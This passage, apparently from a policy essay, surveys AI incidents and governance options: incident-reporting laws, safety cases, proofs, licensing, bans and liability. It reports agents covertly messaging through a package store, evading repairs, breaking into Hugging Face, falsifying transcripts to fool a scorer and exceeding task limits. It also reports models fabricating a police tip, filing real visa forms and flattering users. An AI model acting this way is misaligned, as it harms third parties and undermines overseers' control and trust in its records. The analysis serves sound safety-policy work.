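The trial with users measured approval, which the fault increased, so a larger trial would have produced the same misleading result with more confidence. Boeing's fuselage test had a similar weakness, because it relied on the same assumption as the design. But OpenAI had foreseen sycophancy and could have tested for it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for its models had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had not required a test for it before release.

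OpenAI then added such tests and said it would block a release over bad behaviour even if user ratings looked good. The repair was quick because millions of people could see the fault, and because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and still had the old version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. With that many users, even a rare fault would have been noticed quickly, provided that users recognised it as a fault.

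Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o reversed the increase in flattery, but the model may still have tended to flatter users. A 16-year-old boy had died by suicide about two weeks before the update, and in August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the earlier version had validated his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. If the parents are right, the more serious harm happened in private conversations, where nobody else could notice it and complain.

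### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff saw some of what led to the attack on Hugging Face weeks before it happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI traces these signs to May 2026 in its technical report on the incident.

On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on the internet, which it could not access. It tried to reach them by breaking through Artifactory, a store of software packages and one of the few services it could use. On 12 May another agent lacked a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet,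 and an OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity.

On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test gave themselves administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced it to the test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. It continued until the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable on 4 July. Over the next two days, OpenAI removed the password that the agents shared, blocked the flaws it had found and reported them to the software's maker. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

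The repair worked for one day. On 8 July agents began passing messages in folder names instead of in files, and they soon reached the internet through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's server programs and copied four private code repositories.

During the weeks when the old message board was open, OpenAI was training the agents that later started the new one. The delay in repairing the hole in May and June therefore gave the model practice in using it. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply as training went on. Unlike a crack in one aircraft, a habit that a model acquires in training is present in every copy.

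Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had taken any of its data. On 19 July an alarm about agents inside OpenAI's network led to a separate investigation. Staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the break-in when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the passwords.

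OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July and made the incident public the next day. On 25 July it stopped all work with the model that had caused most of the damage. It has since cut the routes from its research computers to the internet and expanded the automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. If a monitor raises a serious alarm and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The instruction to pause when in doubt is probably more important than the added monitoring, since staff had an alarm on 27 June and let the test continue.

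Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days and received more than a thousand transcripts. They found that many agents had been trying to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. The agents worked out how to produce the required answer but expected a scoring program to check how they had obtained it, so they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about the scorer. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that this was unethical and outside the task.

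The agents also looked for ways to falsify the transcripts of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated contained at least one successful falsification. The falsifications were small and aimed at the scorer rather than at people. But investigators rely on the same transcripts, so they have to consider whether the agent altered them, which accident investigators in aviation do not have to do with an aircraft and its flight recorder.

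OpenAI asked the outsiders to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues also covered some events from late June, but they did not examine the incidents in May, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. Outsiders have therefore checked how the agents behaved, but not how well the staff responded or whether the repairs work.

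### Pauses, and what happened after them

In response to the attack, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, according to Axios. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. A letter published by Rep. Casar's office cites this delay and asks whether Anthropic would hold back comparable work until METR had finished reviewing Anthropic's incidents.

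On 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan of repairs, an agent in training got past a filter meant to control its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the training run. By 25 September the company had also said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* lists the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau among them. It adds that the outside laboratory Transluce recorded a failed attack on the Education Department's site, presumably by agents linked to OpenAI.

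In September, as in July, an agent got around a barrier between it and the internet. The September failure was much smaller, and OpenAI responded within days. The pause was temporary, as OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before the end of the year.

A similar failure occurred at another organisation in October. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in which the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist. They tried to break into its database and posed as its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they recognised the copy and twice went back to the real site.

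Trajectory set the impossible task on purpose, whereas OpenAI had done so by accident. But by October anyone in the industry could have read that agents given impossible tasks might attack other people's systems. Trajectory's own account mentions a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave, so publishing the lesson had not ensured that somebody was watching.

### Forms that nobody meant to send

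On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a set of less serious incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy would not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. Anthropic's models filed 20 visa applications in this way. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), citing a State Department official, dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, whereas HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts both dates in 2026. All 20 applications were incomplete, and the department processed none.

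In another test, on 18 July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a police web page asking for information about a murder in Philadelphia. It invented a sighting of someone near the scene and sent it in. A spam filter stopped the message before detectives saw it. PJ Media reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic said the model seemed to have been writing example text for its task and not trying to mislead anyone.

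Neither incident set off an alarm. Anthropic found them by searching old transcripts, in a review it began in July after its models' break-ins during hacking tests. It missed one incident, from January, in its first review, found it in August, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Few industries could review their past operations so thoroughly. But this method finds failures late, and only those that somebody has thought to look for.

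Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This should prevent a repeat, but it does not explain the behaviour, and it makes the tests less like real use, where agents have internet access. 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn* reports that Sydney Von Arx, head of the safety organisation Nightingale Collective, called the disclosure insufficient and urged Anthropic to investigate the causes more deeply.

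| Failure | Happened | Those responsible noticed | Became public | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | By 29 April | Old version restored, 28–29 April |
| OpenAI agents' message board | From 12 May 2026 | 26 May, in part | 5 August | Partial repair, 5–6 July; repositories disabled, 20 July |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI | Test stopped, 20 July; main model stopped, 25 July |
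| False tip to police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 9 October | Internet access off in internal evaluations, announced 9 October |
| Visa applications | August 2025 or August 2026 (reports differ), and May 2026 | Late September 2026 | 9 October 2026 | The same |
| OpenAI agent passes internet filter | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September | By 25 September | Training run stopped, then a wider pause |
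| Agents probe Epoch AI's site | October 2026 | During the test | 13 November | Redirection to a copy, which failed twice |

### When a company has to report

California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report any *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The developer first decides whether an event counts as one. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From 2027, the office will publish anonymized yearly summaries of the reports.

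An event counts if it meets any of these descriptions:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
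- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not apply within a test designed to provoke such deception.

California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did not reach this threshold, according to Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The wording of the law suggests why. The first three descriptions don't apply, because the attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. The fourth is more debatable, because the agents evaded controls and falsified records in a test designed to provoke hacking, not deception. But they were trying to fool a scoring program, and officials could reasonably doubt that this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most of the law applies only after somebody gets hurt,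 so it provides little of the early evidence that trial and repair requires.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines. A company has two days to report lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

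OpenAI notified the EU about Hugging Face. But as GovAI points out, European rules do not require an independent investigation or require a developer to share the lessons with its competitors.

Both sets of deadlines start when the company learns of an incident. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false police tip and nine more to tell the police. It would therefore have met a 15-day deadline, even though the police heard nothing for 81 days. Under the same rule, a company that never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to report.

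Kara's recommendations address several of these gaps. He wants companies to report *near misses*, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines as events that could have caused harm but did not. He also wants the rules to cover failures during training, testing and internal use, where most of the incidents in the table took place. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to tell whose agents are responsible for an action, which would have helped Hugging Face in July. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases, and somebody would check that the company had made its repairs.

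An investigation is limited by the access investigators get, and those at OpenAI in August had six days. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears, which would be the nearest equivalent to taking apart a failed rudder valve.

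### Federal steps since October

The American government began building a reporting system within days of Anthropic's disclosure. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body, said that companies must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities and repair any harm. It called this "not optional", but PJ Media observes that it did not say what would happen to a company that did not disclose an incident. Hoefer reports that the force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a reporting process.

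The day after that appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two federal security agencies published voluntary guidance. It defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Such an event counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, but not if its main cause is an outsider tricking the agent. The guidance also covers near misses. It recommends that companies keep records that nobody can secretly alter, that they find the root cause, and that they strengthen their controls before they restart a system.

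Under the federal definition, OpenAI would probably have had something to report by 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. California's definition did not require a report even after the break-in. The federal definition is therefore much better suited to learning from small failures, but it appears in guidance that companies are free to ignore.

Companies also have a reason to disclose little about failures. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed and when the engineers knew would help someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent a repeat. Aviation regulators reduce this problem by rewarding people who admit errors, and Kara suggests trying limited legal protection for companies that report early. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) relies more on compulsion. It would treat advanced AI as a "security-critical"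 sector, like nuclear power and aviation, with a legal duty to report incidents.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 18 November and sponsored by a Republican and a Democrat, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. The board would choose cases by majority vote, look for root causes and recommend improvements. It could not make or enforce rules, and its reviews would not assign legal liability.

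The NTSB works under similar limits, but it is independent of the aviation regulator. The new board would be part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helped write the October guidance, so the board might have to judge whether its own agency's advice had contributed to a failure. The bill also focuses on major cyber incidents, which would probably include the attack on Hugging Face but not a false police tip or a stray visa form.

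### What a delay costs

A late repair may have to work on a more capable model than the one that failed. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. In May, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

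Ability grows during a delay in the same way as the number of faulty copies in use. If it doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. With d = 4, models are about 1.4 times as able as the one that failed if a repair comes two months late, and 8 times as able if a rule comes a year late. OpenAI's five-day delay over GPT-4o gives a factor of only 1.03. The 81 days between the false police tip and the call to the police give a factor of 1.6, and the EU's 16-month postponement of some high-risk duties gives a factor of 16.

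The results for longer delays depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's figures from January 2026 give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but about seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole. A year's delay corresponds to a factor of 17 at the faster rate and 3.3 at the slower. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure models that can do more than about 16 hours of work, a level the best models had reached by spring 2026.

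Ability is also different from danger. A model that can complete tasks eight times as long does not do eight times as much harm, because harm depends on what the model tends to do, what it can reach and how well other people defend themselves. Anthropic's Mythos models broke out of their test environments far less often as they became more capable, and the false police tip came from one of the company's smaller models. Danger can also grow faster than ability. If an agent needs ten steps to escape and can manage nine, a slight improvement may let it escape.

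The calculation is most useful as a warning about repairs that depend on the model's limits. OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July failed before a new generation of models had arrived, because the agents could already find another route. A barrier that only just holds against today's model will probably not hold against next year's. By contrast, a rule that staff must stop a test when they cannot explain an alarm does not depend on the model's capability. Mengesha points to another preparation that keeps its value, the standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents, which lets different organisations interpret an event quickly without arguing about terms during a crisis.

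### Caught early, or lucky

On an optimistic reading of this record, the failures stayed small and people learned from them. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days. After the Hugging Face incident, it published a long technical account, gave outsiders access, paused some of its training and changed its procedures. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and reported failures that nobody else had traced to it. Trajectory and Epoch published accounts of the October incident, though nobody required them to. Neely thinks each did so partly because it knew the other would. He compares this with shipping and electrical equipment, where insurers built up safety records long before governments made rules.

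One reason for pessimism is that outside organizations noticed some of the failures. Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did, and Transluce recorded the attempt on the Education Department. Similar failures also occurred in September and October, after OpenAI had published the lessons. One of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. Christiano regards it as close to a rehearsal for a takeover.

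The way the attack ended supports the pessimists. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had finished, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents had also found little that would help them trick the scorer, and activity fell before OpenAI knew that an attack was happening. The harm stayed limited largely because the agents were trying to get a good score on a test and Hugging Face had little that helped them do so.

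Hugging Face found the intrusion and cancelled the stolen passwords without help from OpenAI, so the outcome was not all luck. But a company defending itself this way can only protect its own systems. The agents went from running code on a single part of Hugging Face's network to administrator access across several of its clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI took 12 days from the agents' first contact with the internet to find out and begin shutting them off. An agent trying to copy itself elsewhere would also have to obtain its own weights, which companies guard more closely than a test environment, but it would have had plenty of time to try.

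## What can take the place of a test

Other evidence can sometimes replace a test, as the wartime calculations about the atmosphere did. This is an exception to Premise 3, which states that without tests in advance, people can learn about a hazard only from failures in use. People can also avoid those failures by not building the technology. For advanced AI, the proposed substitutes for a test include written arguments, mathematical proofs, official approval, prohibition and payments for risk. Arguments and proofs supply evidence about the hazard, while the other three mostly determine who decides, or who pays, when there isn't enough evidence.

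### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer has to explain why the evidence is good enough, which a list of completed tests does not do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides the document into a scope, an objective, an argument and the evidence for it. An independent reviewer then checks it, initially assuming that the system is unsafe, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead.

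They sketch an example for a large model that anyone with a free account can use. The last column of the table below adds what must be true for each part to hold.

| Part | In the example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A model trained with 10^26 operations and available online, with an AI assistant that reports suspected misuse to staff | Nobody steals the model or runs it without the safeguards |
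| Claim | The chance that it causes an event killing 1,000 or more people is below one in ten million a year | People can estimate so small a chance |
| Argument | The model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it falls short of certain levels of ability | Experts have thought of every ability that could lead to the harm |
| Evidence | Evaluations, reports from outsiders who attacked the model, and a forecast of how much better tools could improve it | The testers brought out everything the model can do |

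The example safety case also leaves a margin for a year of improvements in tools and instructions and for some further training. Once these have used up the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration and do not claim it would be sufficient.

No accident record could support the figure of one in ten million, because by the rule of 3/n that would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The claim therefore depends entirely on the argument. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and that a model with a flawed safety case has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing the event. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000 a year, which is a hundred times the target. A developer could still write an honest safety case by making a weaker claim.

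The argument that a model is safe because it cannot do harm also fails once the model can, as the best models already can by hacking. The developer then has to argue that safeguards would contain the model or that it would not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of such systems. Claims about how a very capable model would behave face the dilemma that Cohen and his colleagues describe, because a model disposed to do harm would also behave well in the test.

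A claim about containment is easier to check, because people can test the barriers by attacking them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on isolating and monitoring its models. It now favours training frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If the models try their hardest and fail, that is fairly good evidence that the barriers hold against models of the same ability, but weaker evidence about the next generation.

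Other industries adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s showed that companies could follow the design rules without examining whether their systems were safe. The results have been mixed. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people who worked on it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about using them for frontier AI as "nascent".

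### OpenAI's proposal for training

Most safety cases cover the use of a finished product, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

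In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes how OpenAI reviews and pauses training runs. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company has to be ready to pause every affected run.

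The dissenting report addresses the weakness that Haddon-Cave found, because its writer has a reason to doubt what everybody else assumes. But the reviewers work for a company that loses money when it delays a model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, is unsure the guidelines would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would be a very large improvement.

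OpenAI has already acted on evidence that came before any failure in use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs while it held back its largest planned run in August. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and too ready to exceed its instructions. OpenAI learned this without harm to any customer, so premise 3 is too strong for faults that show up in a model's behaviour before release, though a model that hid such faults from its testers would have passed.

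### Mathematical proof

A proof could in principle cover every situation, including those that no tester would think of. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes an approach that requires a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what must not happen, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions will not cause it, or will do so only with a very small probability. For an AI that runs an electricity grid, the model would include the equations for how current flows, and the forbidden outcome might be any line carrying more than its limit. An untrusted AI could search for the proof, because a short, simple program can check whether each step follows.

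Researchers have proved useful things about small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each had 300 artificial neurons, far fewer than a modern language model. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard later showed that a network can violate a property that a verifier has certified, because some verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers.

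Proof is much harder outside the computer, because somebody first has to model the real world. To prove that an AI will never help to make a dangerous virus, researchers would need a complete theory of which genetic sequences are dangerous to people, and biologists don't have one. Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety "probably infeasible" and would settle for a clear argument that others can check. A proof based on an incomplete model could mislead people as badly as the yield calculation for Castle Bravo did.

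Proofs are more promising for the barriers around an AI. In 2009 a group in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, did exactly what its specification required. The proof took about 20 person-years. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a flaw in ordinary software, the kind of fault that such a proof can rule out. AI's recent progress in mathematics may make these proofs much less work. That progress does not help with a danger that nobody included in the specification, such as an agent that persuades an employee to let it out.

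### Approval before release

In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, Congress required drug makers to prove through well-controlled trials that a new drug worked. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote *An FDA for AI?* (2024) with Carson Ezell to examine whether this method would suit AI. The paper defines *approval regulation* as compulsory experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results.

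Credible experiments and a regulator's power to refuse approval depend on each other. A drug company pays for expensive trials because it cannot sell the drug without them, and the FDA can justify a refusal because it has the results. If the experiments are not credible, the regulator can still refuse approval but has little information to guide its decisions. It might approve models from companies it trusts, refuse whatever alarms the public, or follow the government's wishes. Approval could then make things worse by persuading customers that someone had shown the model was safe.

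Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways AI fits the method poorly. It is unclear what a licence would cover, because people keep changing what a model can do by adding tools or further training, whereas a drug is a fixed substance. Drug trials measure known kinds of outcome, but experts disagree about which harms AI could cause and how likely they are. Harm from an AI agent can spread to people who never used it, while a drug mostly harms the person who takes it. Several companies may also share responsibility for one AI system. Carpenter and Ezell expect better evaluations and experience with other kinds of regulation to reduce some of these problems.

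Timing is also a problem, because a model can do harm during training, whereas a drug can't cause side effects until someone takes it. To prevent that harm, a regulator would have to require approval before training, when there is no finished model to test.

*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval and urges governments to consider it seriously, but sets out steps they would have to take first. It notes that the FDA has already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Many of these do one narrow job, such as finding a tumour in a scan, so researchers can compare their answers with those of doctors, which isn't possible with a general-purpose agent.

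In June 2026 the American government in effect vetoed an AI model without an agreed standard of evidence for doing so. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. LawAI calls the government's intervention a "de facto licensing regime" and says that whether the decision was wise depends on whom one believes about how serious the vulnerability behind it was.

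Leading companies now ask for something closer to approval. Quartz (2026) reports that Amodei compared AI with cars, aviation and medicines in June, when Anthropic proposed compulsory tests and fines linked to a company's revenue. At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a set level of ability. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also want limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, because even a fully aligned system might escape control if people could no longer understand it.

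OpenAI would measure ability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. How well a model predicts words is also only loosely related to how dangerous it is, which depends on what it does. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

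### Not building it

Prohibition, which many scientists favour for mirror bacteria, is the only one of these substitutes that needs no evidence about how the finished system would behave. Cohen and his colleagues would prohibit long-term planning agents above a capability threshold. A regulator would judge capability by the resources used to build the agent, such as computation, because an agent could fail an ability test on purpose. Developers would have to report any model that could easily be turned into a forbidden agent, and the regulator would control who could have such models and how they could be used. Less capable agents and systems that do not plan over long periods would remain legal.

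Others would set the limit at superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found, published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there was both broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further with a bill that would outlaw such AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

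Both kinds of ban need a definition that an inspector can apply. Today's models surpass people at some tasks and are much worse at others, so it is unclear when a model as a whole becomes superintelligent. Long-term planning agents are a narrower category, but a developer could train a model on tasks that take a day and then have it carry out hundreds in a row. To catch this, a regulator would have to look at what the whole system does, as well as how the developer trained the model.

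A ban is easiest to enforce while the forbidden work needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,600 in four years. A ban would therefore have to cover smaller and smaller projects, and would probably delay the forbidden systems rather than prevent them. The delay would still be valuable if researchers used it to find better evidence.

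The most common objection to slowing AI development is that rivals could get ahead. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing it was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also argues that the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI, rather than being a fixed probability. He wants a slower pace, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successors. The Greek news site InfoCom reports that Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days, and that Amodei wants to block chip sales to China so that American companies can be more careful.

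The objection is stronger against a ban in one country than against an international agreement, because loss of control would threaten every country. It is still uncertain whether governments could verify such an agreement.

### Paying for near misses

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for hazards that a regulator would miss. But it will disregard harms larger than it could pay for, and after some catastrophes no court would be left to collect the money. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, a court should make the developer compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages based on the larger risk it took.

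Weil imagines an AI that has to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Compensation would cover their injuries. But the incident also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive or coerce people to achieve its goal, and was lucky that the goal was so limited.

Suppose a court finds that releasing a model created a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion. If the model is likely to cause 20 smaller harms of a similar kind, the developer should pay $50 million in punitive damages for each. The developer then pays for the catastrophic risk in advance, when it causes harms small enough for it to cover. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to examine the developers'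 models.

The proposal partly answers the problem that optimistic developers expect to pay too little. Under Weil's rule, the court estimates the chance of catastrophe, so a developer could ignore the cost only if it were also optimistic about small failures. But experts cannot agree on the probability the court would need. American judges would also have to depart from existing law, which generally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has said that such damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If victims received $2 million in compensation, a punitive award of $50 million would be 25 times as much.

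Weil's method also needs small harms to happen and to reach a court. It would work well for a case like the attack on Hugging Face, where the damage was limited but revealing. A developer whose first serious failure was irrecoverable would pay nothing, and the method gives companies another reason to keep near misses secret. According to InfoCom, Amodei's outline for legislation preserves ordinary liability even for companies that obey the new safety rules. Ordinary damages would cover only harm that had already happened.

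### Anthropic's draft bill

The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would let a court act before a catastrophe. CNA reports that the government could have a model halted if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would examine the companies periodically and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

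Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the department could not halt the model without persuading a federal judge in Washington, and that no other agency could order a halt independently. These limits would prevent a repeat of the sudden action in June. The bill would also override state rules on disclosing risks, outside audits and reporting incidents.

Weil's rule would apply after a small harm and requires only an estimate of the larger risk. The draft bill does not require that any harm has occurred, but the government has to show that a very large harm is imminent. Evaluators might be able to show this for a model that could clearly help to build a weapon. They probably could not show it for loss of control, because nobody can test whether a capable agent would take a real chance to escape.

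American chemical regulation shows how hard this kind of burden can be to meet. In 1989, after ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos, whose dangers were already well known. A court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not shown that less burdensome rules would not be enough.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives. The FRONTIER Act lists unauthorised access to a model as a critical safety incident (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Neither bill had become law by the end of November. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the prospects for legislation to change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though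 the White House may resist.

Amodei's November outline would require more of developers than the October draft. It would let a regulator block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed certain thresholds if its safeguards had not improved to match. The government would have to show only that the model was capable and poorly protected, not that a disaster was imminent.

### Who has to prove what

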